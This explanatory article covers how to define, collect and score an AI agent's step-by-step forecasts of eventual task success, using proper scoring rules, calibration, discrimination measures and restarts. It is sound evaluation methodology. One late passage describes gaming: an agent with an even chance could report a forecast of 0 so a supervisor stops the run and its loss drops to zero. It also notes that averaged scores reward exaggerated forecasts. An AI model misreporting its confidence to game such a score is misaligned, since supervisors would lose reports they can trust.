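# Scoring an AI agent's running forecasts of whether it will finish its task

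## What a running forecast predicts and what makes it good

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads the result before choosing the next action. A long task can take hundreds of steps, and the person who set it often learns only at the end whether it succeeded. A running forecast gives that person an earlier estimate. At every step, the agent or a second model following its work states the probability that the task will end in success. Broadcasters do something similar during a football match when they update the home side's probability of winning after every goal.

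An agent's running forecasts are easy to produce but hard to judge. A failure after a forecast of 0.7 doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because three in ten runs with that forecast should fail. Judging the forecasts requires a precise definition of what is being predicted and a scoring rule under which the agent does best, on average, by reporting its true estimate.

### The run, the forecast and its target

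A run, or trajectory, is one attempt by an agent at one task. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain of actions, observations and environment states that continues until a termination rule applies, such as when the agent submits an answer or the user sends a stop signal. The prefix at step t is everything that has happened up to that step, including the task description. The outcome Y is 1 if the run ends in success and 0 if it does not. Tasks with partial credit need a cut-off for what counts as success. The running forecast F_t is the probability of eventual success stated at step t, based only on the prefix.

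What F_t ought to equal is the true continuation probability, q_t. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write it as

q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t),

where H_t is the history up to step t, and they give it a concrete reading. Freeze the run at step t, restart it many times from that prefix with the same agent under the same conditions, and count the share of restarts that succeed. So q_t is a fact about the agent and its situation, whatever the agent reports. An agent can state 0.9 at a point from which it would succeed one time in five.

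Eventual success differs from the correctness of the current step, but the literature mixes the two. Models that score the intermediate steps of a solution are called process reward models, and the term covers both kinds of score, according to a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). For agents, the correctness of a step is often not even well defined. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then undoes the mistake with the back button, and another that must leave the page it wants to comment on in order to log in. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, chooses eventual success as the target for this reason, since many paths lead to the goal and several actions may be right at once. In mathematics, a step can be plainly wrong, but the two targets still differ because a model can reach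 a right answer through a wrong step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained one model on 860,000 samples with labels derived from eventual success and another on 264,000 with human judgements of each step. On a test of finding the first wrong step, the first model scored 40.1 and the second 56.5 (F1, a measure that combines two accuracy rates, out of 100).

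### Estimating the target

A single run gives only a 1 or a 0, but running several continuations from the same prefix gives an estimate of q_t. If K of N continuations succeed, the estimate is K/N, with a standard error of √(q_t(1 − q_t)/N). When q_t = 0.5, ten continuations give a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large to tell an even chance from a two-in-three chance. A hundred continuations reduce it to 0.05 but take ten times as much compute. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the same prefix success probability for step-by-step solutions and learns it from a finite number of continuations. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), which deals with single answers, averages the grades of several independent answers and describes the average as unbiased but specific to the model that gave the answers.

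For an agent, the environment must also be restored to its state at the end of the prefix. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replays the recorded actions in a fresh container to restore the workspace to its state after a chosen turn, then has a model continue from there. This works for files and shell commands, but a live website or an exchange with a human customer can't be restored as cleanly.

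Raghu and colleagues carried out the procedure on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers need facts from more than one document. They took 100 runs that had hit a seven-step limit, resumed each up to ten times, and kept the 87 with enough usable continuations. The mean estimate was 0.240, but few prefixes were close to it. When resumed, 67.8% never succeeded and 23.0% succeeded more than half the time. A prefix that never succeeded could still have a nonzero q, because a prefix with q = 0.1 fails nine times in a row 39% of the time.

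Zhang and colleagues compare "soft" labels, the share of eight completions that succeed, with "hard" labels, which are 1 if any of the eight succeeds. Hard labels are a common shortcut, but they do not estimate q_t. For a prefix with q = 0.2, the hard label is 1 about 83% of the time. Hard labels may be a reasonable way to judge whether the problem is still solvable from that prefix, but a forecaster trained on them would be far too optimistic.

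Part of the environment is hidden from the agent. Oh and colleagues give the example of a database that the agent can see only through its tools. Suppose half of the tasks of some kind contain a broken file, and the agent has not yet opened the file in its own task. Every restart from the actual workspace meets the same file, so the share of restarts that succeed reflects whether that file is broken. But a forecaster who has only the visible history can at best average over the two possibilities. A gap between a forecast and a replayed success rate can therefore come from missing information as well as bad judgement.

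### What the probability depends on

The phrase "same agent under the same conditions" matters because q_t can change by tens of percentage points when the conditions change.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model begin a software repair and another finish it. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues with tests attached. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone solved 60.7% of the matched tasks. When the stronger Opus 4.7 took over Haiku's unfinished runs, the solve rate was 69.2%, and Opus starting from scratch solved 79.2%. In the GPT-5.6 pair, Luna alone solved 58.7%, and the rate was also higher, at 67.5%, when Sol took over.

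The new agent's success also depends on what it gets to read. Sol succeeded 67.5% of the time when it inherited Luna's edited files with the record of how Luna had produced them, and 79.7% when it inherited the same files without that record. The prefix therefore includes the text in the model's context as well as the state of the workspace. Timing matters too. Li and colleagues found that the small model Qwen3.8-27B completed 69.9% of a set of long coding tasks when it took over from Kimi K3 30% of the way through, and 76.1% when it took over at 75%.

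An agent's chance of success also depends on its budget of steps or tokens. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in an environment, each task has a shortest path to the goal. Agents without earlier experience succeeded 0.0% of the time when they had no steps to spare beyond that path, and their success rate rose steadily as the allowance grew to six extra steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that two unnamed models had hit the token limit on about 81% and 19% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed. Predicting whether the first model will succeed therefore largely means predicting whether it will finish within the limit. If running out of steps counts as failure, all 87 HotpotQA prefixes had a success probability of zero at the moment they stopped, but with more steps the average was 0.24. Both figures are correct, so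 a forecaster has to know whether to predict success within the step limit or with more steps.

The last condition is easy to overlook because it concerns how the forecast itself is used. People collect forecasts of failure to act on them, and acting changes the outcome. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model that told failing runs from successful ones very well, and then let it interrupt runs. On HotpotQA, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to 38.0% when the critic's alarm undid the latest action and made the agent try again. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where most runs fail anyway, a warning message raised another agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. In both cases, we can't tell from the outcomes after the interruption whether the original forecast was right. If a run gets an alarm at F_t = 0.2,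 receives help and succeeds, the forecast may still have been exactly right, since the run may have had a 20% chance of success without help.

Medical forecasting has had this problem for longer. A model that predicts heart attacks is trained on patient records that include people who began taking statins after the time of the forecast. *Prediction meets causal inference* describes four ways to handle such later treatment, each giving the forecast a different meaning. One ignores the treatment and forecasts the risk under routine care, which holds only where doctors keep prescribing in roughly the same way. For an agent, the equivalent forecast would be the chance of success under the usual supervision. That is a sensible quantity, but it goes out of date whenever supervisors change their habits. The continuation probability q_t instead assumes that nobody intervenes after step t.

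### Why the target has no predictable drift

Under fixed conditions, q_t goes up and down as the run unfolds. Raghu and colleagues stress that a well-calibrated agent should lower its forecast after a harmful action and raise it after finding useful evidence. The forecast differs from a measure of progress because deleting one file can reduce the chance of success to zero, even when a run is 90% complete.

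What q_t cannot do is move in a direction that one could have foretold. Take a run that starts at q = 0.5. After one step it moves to 0.8 or to 0.2 with equal chance (the agent runs a test, perhaps, and the test passes or fails), and then the outcome comes out. The average of the two possible values is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5,

exactly where the run began. This is no accident of the numbers. From any prefix the run can branch in several ways, each with its own probability and its own chance of success. The chance of success now is the average of the chances on the branches, weighted by how likely each branch is, and that average is also the expected value of q at the next step. In symbols,

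E(q_{t+1} | H_t) = q_t.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property also holds for the last move. From 0.8, the forecast goes to 1 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2, which averages to 0.8.

In practice, a forecaster who states 0.5 now but expects to state 0.6 after the next step should state 0.6 now. The property also limits how much an honest forecast can be expected to move over a whole run, so forecasts can be tested without access to q_t.

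Among the runs that end in success, q drifts upward on average. In the example, four-fifths of the successful runs pass through 0.8 and one-fifth through 0.2, so their average after the first step is 0.68. This doesn't violate the martingale property, because picking out the successes uses knowledge that nobody had at the time. The property holds only if the conditions stay the same. If a stronger model takes over halfway, the probability jumps, and the martingale for the old agent doesn't account for the jump.

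### Scores for a single forecast

A scoring rule turns one forecast and one outcome into a number. Some authors, including Raghu and colleagues and Hathidara, write scores as rewards, where higher is better. The two standard rules below are written as losses, where lower is better.

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (F − Y)², so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the run succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails.

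The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the agent succeeds and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it fails.

Both are strictly proper, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability, and only then. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

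q(1 − F)² + (1 − q)F² = q(1 − q) + (F − q)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the run, which no forecaster at that step can remove. The second is the extra expected loss from forecasting something other than q, and it is zero only when F = q. For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero also gives F = q.

Some plausible scores, such as the absolute difference |F − Y|, lack this property. If q = 0.8, the honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.2, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating.

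The two proper rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a run fails, moving the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the Brier loss from 0.81 to 0.98, but it doubles the log loss, from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of exactly 1 on a run that fails has an infinite log loss. This can be a problem with language models, which tend to give round numbers.

### Measures for a set of forecasts

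The remaining measures describe many forecasts together. Suppose twenty runs each receive one forecast. Ten get 0.9, and six of them succeed. The other ten get 0.4, and four succeed, so half of all the runs succeed.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The forecasts of 0.9 are miscalibrated, but those of 0.4 are calibrated because the agent finished its task in four in ten of those cases.

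Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this. It groups the forecasts into bins (Hathidara uses ten of equal width), takes the absolute difference between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. For the twenty runs, ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.4| = 0.15.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The twenty runs give 100 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher forecast in 36 pairs and the two tie in 48, so AUROC is (36 + 24)/100 = 0.60. Real agents' forecasts often have AUROCs near this value. Oh and colleagues averaged the confidence that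 two models stated during each run on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.69.

Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate cases with different success rates. It is the average squared distance between the success rate in each group and the overall rate: 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5)² + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5)² = 0.01. This is very low because the success rates were 0.6 for cases forecast at 0.9 and 0.4 for cases forecast at 0.4, both close to the overall rate of 0.5.

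AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, as Raghu and colleagues point out, so it would still be 0.60 if the ten runs at 0.9 had received 0.41 instead. But someone who stops runs when the forecast falls below 0.5 would then stop all ten. ECE measures calibration but not how well the forecasts separate runs that succeed from runs that fail. The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation. Its average over a set of forecasts equals a calibration term, minus resolution, plus the uncertainty of the overall success rate. For the twenty runs that is 0.045 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.285, which matches the mean of the twenty squared errors.

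### Four forecasters on one run

Four forecasters watch the earlier run that starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2, and all see the same evidence. The honest forecaster states q at both points. The constant one says 0.5 both times. The overreacting one starts at 0.5, then jumps to 0.95 on good news or 0.05 on bad news. The optimistic one says 0.9 both times.

| Forecaster | First forecast | Second forecast | Expected Brier loss, first | Expected Brier loss, second |
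|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overreacting | 0.5 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| Optimistic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Each entry follows from the formula q(1 − q) + (F − q)². At the first forecast, the unavoidable part, q(1 − q), is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and three of the four forecasters add nothing to it. The optimist adds (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. By the second forecast, the evidence has reduced the unavoidable part to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the honest forecaster adds nothing to it. The overreacting forecaster is off by 0.15 after either good or bad news, which adds 0.15² = 0.0225. The constant forecaster is off by 0.3, which adds 0.09. The optimist is off by 0.1 after good news and by 0.7 after bad news, which adds 0.25 on average.

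Exaggerating real evidence thus adds a quarter as much loss as ignoring it, at least with these numbers and under this score. ECE would rank the two in the opposite order. Raghu and colleagues use the same pair of probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, to show that a constant forecast of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, just like the honest forecast, because half of all runs succeed. The constant forecast has a resolution of 0 and the honest one has a resolution of 0.09, which is exactly the difference between their second Brier losses.

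The first column of losses cannot distinguish honest, constant and overreacting forecasters, however many runs one collects. Their losses differ only after evidence has come in and each forecaster has had the chance to respond to it, which is why it is necessary to score the whole sequence and not just the opening forecast.

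## Collecting forecasts at each point of a run

Scoring a sequence of forecasts makes sense only if every forecast answers the same question and uses only information available to the forecaster at that step. Both conditions are easy to break by accident, and whether they hold depends on who makes the forecast, how the question is worded and when it is asked.

### Who makes the forecast

Using the acting agent as the forecaster takes the least extra compute. Raghu and colleagues had their agent return four fields at every step: its reasoning, its next action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a sentence explaining the confidence. Hathidara's agent writes an action on one line and a whole number from 0 to 100 on the next. In both formats the number comes after the action but before the environment responds, so the forecast is based on a prefix that includes the action just chosen. If the agent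 has just decided to delete a directory, its forecast should already account for that decision.

Inline forecasts stay in the agent's context, where they can affect what it does next. An agent that has just forecast a low chance of success may change its approach or give up, so its success rate may differ from what it would be without forecasts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the agent for its estimate in a separate message after every tool call (each command it ran). They also told it at the outset that they were evaluating its estimates and not its success, but that it should still try its best. The agent may behave differently than it would if its instructions mentioned only the task. A cleaner method is to copy the conversation at each step, ask for the forecast in the copy and then discard the copy. This leaves the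 original run unaffected, but the model has to process the context an extra time for each forecast.

A second agent can also read the record. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), this agent used the same model as the agent doing the work. It could look through the code repository but couldn't change files or run anything, because test results would have revealed the answer. A standard review of one finished patch took 12.7 steps on average and cost $0.23. At that price, a review after each of 70 tool calls would cost about $16 per run.

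A reviewer that starts fresh each time may find a problem at step 20 and overlook it at step 30, so its forecast can rise even though nothing in the run has improved. The martingale property assumes that the forecaster never forgets. Passing the notes from each review to the next reduces such oversights.

The remaining option is a monitor, usually a much smaller model trained on finished runs with known outcomes. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) gave their monitor features of the first few turns, such as message lengths, error words and repetition. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take the acting model's internal activations as input. Probes require access to the model's weights and the exact tokens of the run. To check that their probes could find a signal if one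 existed, they added a feature that encoded the outcome, and AUROC rose to 1. When they shuffled the outcomes, it stayed near 0.5.

Monitors and probes don't disturb the agent, but they can learn to recognise tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore kept all attempts at a task together, in either the training data or the test data.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Step Matters* that uncertainty measures based on agreement between several attempts at a task need completed answers or runs, so they can't provide a running forecast during the first attempt.

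### What exactly to ask

After each tool call, Barkan and colleagues told the model how many of its 70 calls it had used and asked how likely it was to resolve the issue "with your remaining tool calls". That wording makes the budget part of the forecast. For HotpotQA, Raghu and colleagues asked for the probability that the task would "eventually be solved correctly from the current state". Their instructions left out the seven-step limit, which stopped 458 of the 2,000 runs, so a model that answered 0.7 may have been forecasting success with unlimited steps. For τ²-bench and for WebShop, a simulated online shop, they asked only for a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0, which a model could interpret as confidence in its next action.

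A complete question specifies the event, the remaining budget and what happens when the budget runs out. For a coding agent, the question could be "What is the probability that the code you submit will pass the hidden tests if you carry on alone with your remaining 43 tool calls? Running out of calls before submitting counts as failure."

The wording should also stay the same throughout the run, because a new wording can change the forecast without any new evidence. Kaddour and colleagues had reviewers assess the same finished patches under two instructions, one to judge whether the patch was correct and one to look for bugs first. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding instruction lowered the average estimate by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 for patches that failed, so the forecasts were lower but no better at distinguishing the two groups. With Claude Opus 4.5, estimates fell by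 8 points for patches that passed and 16 for those that failed. This suggests that looking for bugs produced some real evidence, although with 100 tasks the difference could be chance (p = 0.09).

### When to ask

Asking the agent for a forecast at every step gives the full sequence. When that requires too many queries, an evaluator can ask at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run, as Kaddour and colleagues did. These points can't be identified during the run, because its length isn't yet known.

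This matters even if the forecaster never sees the percentage. Suppose that successful runs always take 20 steps and failed runs always take 80. At the 25% mark, the successful runs have taken 5 steps and the failed ones 20, so a forecaster that only counts steps separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. At step 5, the count is the same for every run, and the same forecaster has an AUROC of 0.5. Stated confidence can reveal a run's length in the same way. If an agent's confidence falls by one point per step whatever happens, it will be lower at the 25% mark in longer runs.

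Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on Automata, a monitor that summarises a run as moves between a small number of states. Its AUROC was 0.630 at 25% of the final length. At a fixed turn, with about the same number of turns available, its AUROC was 0.566, so it lost about half of its advantage over chance. The final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

Checkpoints at fixed steps (such as 5, 10 and 20), fixed token counts or fixed fractions of the budget avoid this leak. For example, if the agent is permitted 70 calls, anyone can tell after call 35 that it has used half its budget.

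Excluding short runs also requires knowing each run's final length. *Last Step Matters* places eleven evenly spaced checkpoints in each run and leaves out runs with fewer than eleven steps. A supervisor at step 3 can't know whether the current run will be long enough to be included. The results can therefore show how a signal developed in runs that reached at least eleven steps, but not how well it would have worked at step 3 across all runs.

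### When runs end at different times

A drawback of fixed checkpoints is that fewer runs reach the later ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used about 80,000 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program in which a model repairs software. Of these, 79,929 were available at turn 2, 63,657 at turn 10 and 35,554 at turn 20. If the easy tasks finish first, the later checkpoints contain mostly hard ones, and the average score can change even if the forecaster's skill does not.

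One remedy is to follow only the runs that reach a late checkpoint. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns and compared the forecasts made at earlier turns of those runs. AUROC between attempts at the same task still rose as the runs went on, so the loss of short runs could not explain the rise. But this method still selects runs by length, so the result at turn 1 applies only to runs that reached turn 10.

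The alternative is to keep every run and use a finished run's outcome as its forecast from then on. A run that succeeded at step 12 has a forecast of 1 at every later checkpoint, and one that failed has a forecast of 0. This matches the definition of q_t, which equals the outcome once the outcome is known, so the martingale property still holds.

Carrying runs forward makes late scores look good, however. Suppose that six of ten runs have ended by step 20, four in success and two in failure. The other four each have a forecast of 0.5, and two of them will succeed. The Brier loss is 0.25 for the runs still going, but only

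(6 × 0 + 4 × 0.25)/10 = 0.10

for all ten. A baseline that always states the overall success rate of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24 at the start. If its finished runs also move to their outcomes, its loss at step 20 is 0.104, although it has learned nothing about the runs still going. The baseline therefore needs the same treatment as the forecaster, and the loss for unfinished runs belongs beside the overall figure.

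Barkan and colleagues instead carried forward the agent's last forecast before submitting. This suits tasks where hidden tests decide the outcome later, because submitting the work doesn't reveal whether it passed. It also keeps AUROC a measure of what the agent knew. Carrying forward the outcome, as 0 or 1, would rank the finished runs perfectly against each other whatever the agent had forecast. That method suits an observer who learns the result as soon as the run ends. Runs that stop before anyone knows their outcome need separate treatment because they have no result to carry forward.

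### Turning a raw signal into a probability

Some signals aren't probabilities of success to begin with. Before each token, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and entropy measures how evenly it spreads them. Raghu and colleagues average the entropy H over a step, using the five likeliest tokens, and convert it to a confidence of

1 − H/ln 5.

This score is 1 when all the probability is on one token and 0 when it is spread evenly over five. An average entropy of 0.16 gives a score of 0.90. The score measures how predictable the text was, so a score of 0.90 is no reason to expect nine in ten such runs to succeed.

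Platt scaling turns such a number into a probability by fitting a curve to runs with known outcomes. It first converts the signal F to log-odds, x = ln(F/(1 − F)), and then computes

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bx)).

The fitted number a moves all the forecasts up or down, while b stretches them apart or squeezes them together.

The curve must be fitted and scored on different runs. Raghu and colleagues split their runs into two halves with similar success rates, fitted a curve on each half and applied it to the other. They kept all steps of a run in the same half because those steps share one outcome. On τ²-bench, where 44% of the runs succeeded, stated confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 became 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. If a curve sloped downwards, so that higher confidence meant a lower chance of success, they replaced it with the success rate of the half it was fitted on.

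Repeated attempts at one task should also stay on the same side of the split. The 201 τ²-bench runs came from a sample of 90 tasks but were split by run. The harm is probably small, because a curve with only two fitted numbers can barely memorise tasks, but a monitor that reads the text of the run could easily do so.

A single curve also treats a forecast of 0.9 the same way at step 2 and at step 40. If runs with the same forecast finish at different rates depending on the step, the step number can be a second input, though the fit then needs more runs.

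Scaling can correct the overall level of the forecasts better than a new prompt can. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues report that the bug-finding prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, while Platt scaling of the ordinary answers lowered it to 0.01. However, always forecasting the success rate would achieve an equally low ECE. Both the raw and scaled forecasts are worth scoring, because the scaled ones show how much information the agent's answers contain, while a user who sees only the raw answers needs to know how good those are.

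### Missing, rounded and extreme answers

Agents sometimes leave out the forecast or write it in the wrong format. Hathidara replaces such answers with 0.5, and when there are many, these replacements can dominate the results. In one test on WebShop, the untrained model gave a properly formatted confidence in only 8% of samples and had an AUROC of 0.502. If the other 92% all count as 0.5 and are equally common among successes and failures, about 85% of success-failure pairs are ties. AUROC then couldn't exceed about 0.58 even if every other pair were in the right order. A low AUROC may therefore show mainly that the model rarely gave a usable forecast.

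A default of 0.5 for missing forecasts can also look like a real answer. On ALFWorld, Hathidara's untrained agent stated exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. The data should therefore record separately whether each forecast was missing.

When a model gives a malformed answer, Raghu and colleagues' program lets it repair the answer up to twice, then ends the run and excludes it from scoring rather than filling in a forecast. On WebShop, 192 of 500 runs ended because of malformed output. These runs are unlikely to be a random sample, since a model that can't follow the format may well be struggling with the task too. For a running forecast, the agent's previous forecast is a reasonable substitute after a failed retry, because a user watching the run would still see it. The results should include the share of forecasts that were substituted.

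Rounding does little harm under the Brier score. Rounding an honest forecast to the nearest 0.05 moves it by at most 0.025, which adds at most 0.025² ≈ 0.0006 to the expected loss. Under the log score, though, rounding 0.996 up to 1 makes the loss infinite if the run fails, as does rounding 0.004 down to 0 if the run succeeds.

Evaluators usually keep log loss finite by limiting how close a forecast can come to 0 or 1. Raghu and colleagues use a margin of one in a million, so a forecast of 1.00 on a failed run has a log loss of −ln 0.000001 = 13.8. Their raw τ²-bench confidences had an average log loss of 6.35, against 0.69 for a constant forecast. A forecast of 0.95 on a failed run has a loss of only 3.0, so most of the 6.35 must come from forecasts at or very near 1.00, and its size depends heavily on the margin. An agent that answers in whole percentages may mean anything from 99.5% upwards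 when it says 100. A margin of 0.005 would fit that rounding and reduce the loss for a 100% forecast on a failed run to 5.3. The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the outcomes.

### Checking a forecast by restarting the run

Restarts from the same prefix can also test a single forecast. With 20 restarts and q_t = 0.5, the standard error is about 0.11, so the restarts can show that a forecast of 0.9 is much too high, but not that a forecast of 0.6 is slightly too high. It takes 100 restarts to separate 0.5 from 0.6 by two standard errors.

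The noise also makes good forecasts look worse than they are. If q̂ is the share of N restarts that succeed, the expected squared gap between forecast and estimate is

E(F − q̂)² = (F − q_t)² + q_t(1 − q_t)/N.

With 20 restarts, a perfect forecast of 0.5 therefore has an average squared gap of 0.0125. Subtracting q̂(1 − q̂)/(N − 1) from each squared gap removes this excess on average.

The forecast being scored must come from the original run. Raghu and colleagues kept those forecasts fixed and used the continuations only to estimate q_t. Existing data may be enough to estimate q_t at the start of a task, because repeated attempts are restarts from an empty prefix. For example, one collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used has ten attempts by the same model at each of 500 tasks.

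To find out whether forecasts are too high on average, it is better to restart from many prefixes a few times each than from a few prefixes many times. The extreme case is one continuation per prefix, which an ordinary collection of finished runs already provides. Many restarts from the same prefix are worth running when the question is about a particular point in a run. For example, if an agent's forecast drops from 0.8 to 0.3 after a failed test, restarts from just before and just after the test can show whether its chance of success really fell. With 20 restarts on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.16, which is small enough to detect a fall of 0.5 but not a fall of 0.1.

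## Scoring the whole sequence with a proper rule

A finished run leaves a list of forecasts and a single outcome. To turn them into one number, an evaluator can score each forecast against the outcome with one of the rules for single forecasts, then take a weighted sum. Raghu and colleagues call this the Trajectory Proper Score. Written as a loss, it is

L = w_1 S(F_1, Y) + w_2 S(F_2, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y),

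where T is the number of steps, S is a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score, and the weights w_t are positive and usually add up to 1. The weights express how much the evaluator cares about each part of the run.

The four forecasters from the earlier example each made two forecasts. If we score each forecast with the Brier score and give it a weight of one half, the honest forecaster has an expected loss of (0.25 + 0.16)/2 = 0.205. The expected loss is 0.216 for the overreacting forecaster, 0.25 for the constant one and 0.41 for the optimistic one.

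Many evaluations of agents first reduce the forecasts to one number, such as their average, and then score that number. In the same example, this order rewards exaggeration. After good news, the honest forecaster's average is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, which is 0.15 below the true probability of 0.8. The overreacting forecaster's average is (0.5 + 0.95)/2 = 0.725, which is only 0.075 below it. The errors are the same size after bad news, so the expected loss is 0.183 for the honest forecaster and 0.166 for the overreacting one. Raghu and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster can score worse in this way under the plain average, any weighted average and the minimum. Scoring only the last forecast doesn't penalise honesty, but it lets the agent state anything before the final step without affecting its score.

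### Why honest reporting is optimal

The proof treats each step of the run separately. At step t the prefix is fixed, and so is the forecast F_t, because the forecaster saw only the prefix. Given that prefix, the run will succeed with probability q_t. The forecast's expected Brier loss is therefore q_t(1 − q_t) + (F_t − q_t)², as in the single-forecast case.

Next, multiply by the weight w_t, average over all the prefixes that could have arisen, and add up the steps. The expected loss for the run is

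E(L) = Σ w_t E[q_t(1 − q_t)] + Σ w_t E[(F_t − q_t)²].

The forecaster cannot change the first sum. The second is never negative, and because every weight is positive, it is zero only if F_t = q_t at every step. The forecaster therefore reaches the minimum only by always reporting honestly. For the log score or any other strictly proper rule, that rule's excess loss replaces the squared gap, and it is also zero only when F_t = q_t.

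The proof holds even though all the forecasts share one outcome and their errors are therefore far from independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values however the terms are related. A forecaster also can't gain by trading one step off against another. An agent that said 0.9 at step 3 and now believes 0.2 gets the best expected score by saying 0.2, even if that looks inconsistent.

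The proof assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Suppose a supervisor stops any run with a forecast below 0.1 and counts it as a failure. An agent with an even chance of success has an expected Brier loss of 0.25 if it forecasts 0.5. If it forecasts 0, the supervisor stops the run and the loss is zero. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives more examples in which a rule that is strictly proper in the ordinary sense stops being proper once forecasts affect events. It is safest to score forecasts on runs where nobody acts on them.

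### Scoring forecasts in sequence before agents

The idea of judging a forecaster on a whole sequence came from weather forecasting. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), the statistician Philip Dawid credits meteorologists with developing proper scoring rules and with the calibration methods that led him to think about sequences of forecasts. He called his approach "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Its central principle, stated in *Prequential probability* (2009), is to test a forecaster using only the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed, ignoring the strategy behind them. This suits agents because an evaluator can score an agent's stated confidence, a probe's output and a monitor's estimate in the same way.

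An agent predicts the same outcome repeatedly and learns the answer only at the end. In Dawid's scheme, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes, each outcome is predicted exactly once. A weather forecaster works this way, predicting tomorrow's rain, seeing whether it rains, and moving on to the next day. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization* (2021) proves that the average of proper scores is itself proper in that setting.

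This difference doesn't affect the proof, but it does affect how much evidence the runs provide. Two hundred runs of 20 steps give 4,000 scored forecasts but only 200 outcomes. Treating the 4,000 scores as independent could make the standard error too small by a factor of up to √20, or about 4.5. The evaluator should compute one loss per run, then the standard error across runs.

Detecting a small difference between forecasters takes a fair number of runs. The honest and overreacting forecasters differ by 0.011 in expected loss, but the difference on a single run has a standard deviation of 0.06. Even when both forecast the same runs, the expected difference reaches two standard errors only after about 115 runs.

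### What the choice of rule implies about costs

All strictly proper rules have the same best forecast and differ only in how heavily they penalize other forecasts.

Suppose a supervisor lets a run continue when the forecast is above some threshold c and stops it otherwise. The penalty is c for continuing a run that fails and 1 − c for stopping a run that would have succeeded. If the true probability of success is q, the average penalty is (1 − q)c for continuing and q(1 − c) for stopping. Continuing has the lower average penalty exactly when q is greater than c, so c is the right threshold for these penalties. For example, if finishing a run costs $10 and success is worth $40, it makes sense to continue whenever q is above 0.25. If success is worth $10 but a failed run causes $30 of damage, the threshold is 0.75.

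A proper rule adds up these penalties over many supervisors with different thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold between 0 and 1 equal weight. If the forecast is 0.8 and the run fails, every supervisor with a threshold c below 0.8 will have continued the run and incurs a penalty of c. Integrating c from 0 to 0.8 gives 0.32, and doubling that gives the Brier loss of 0.64.

The log score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. It suits users who need to tell 99% from 99.9%, perhaps because they leave the agent unattended, but is a poor match for users deciding whether to give a run another hour of compute.

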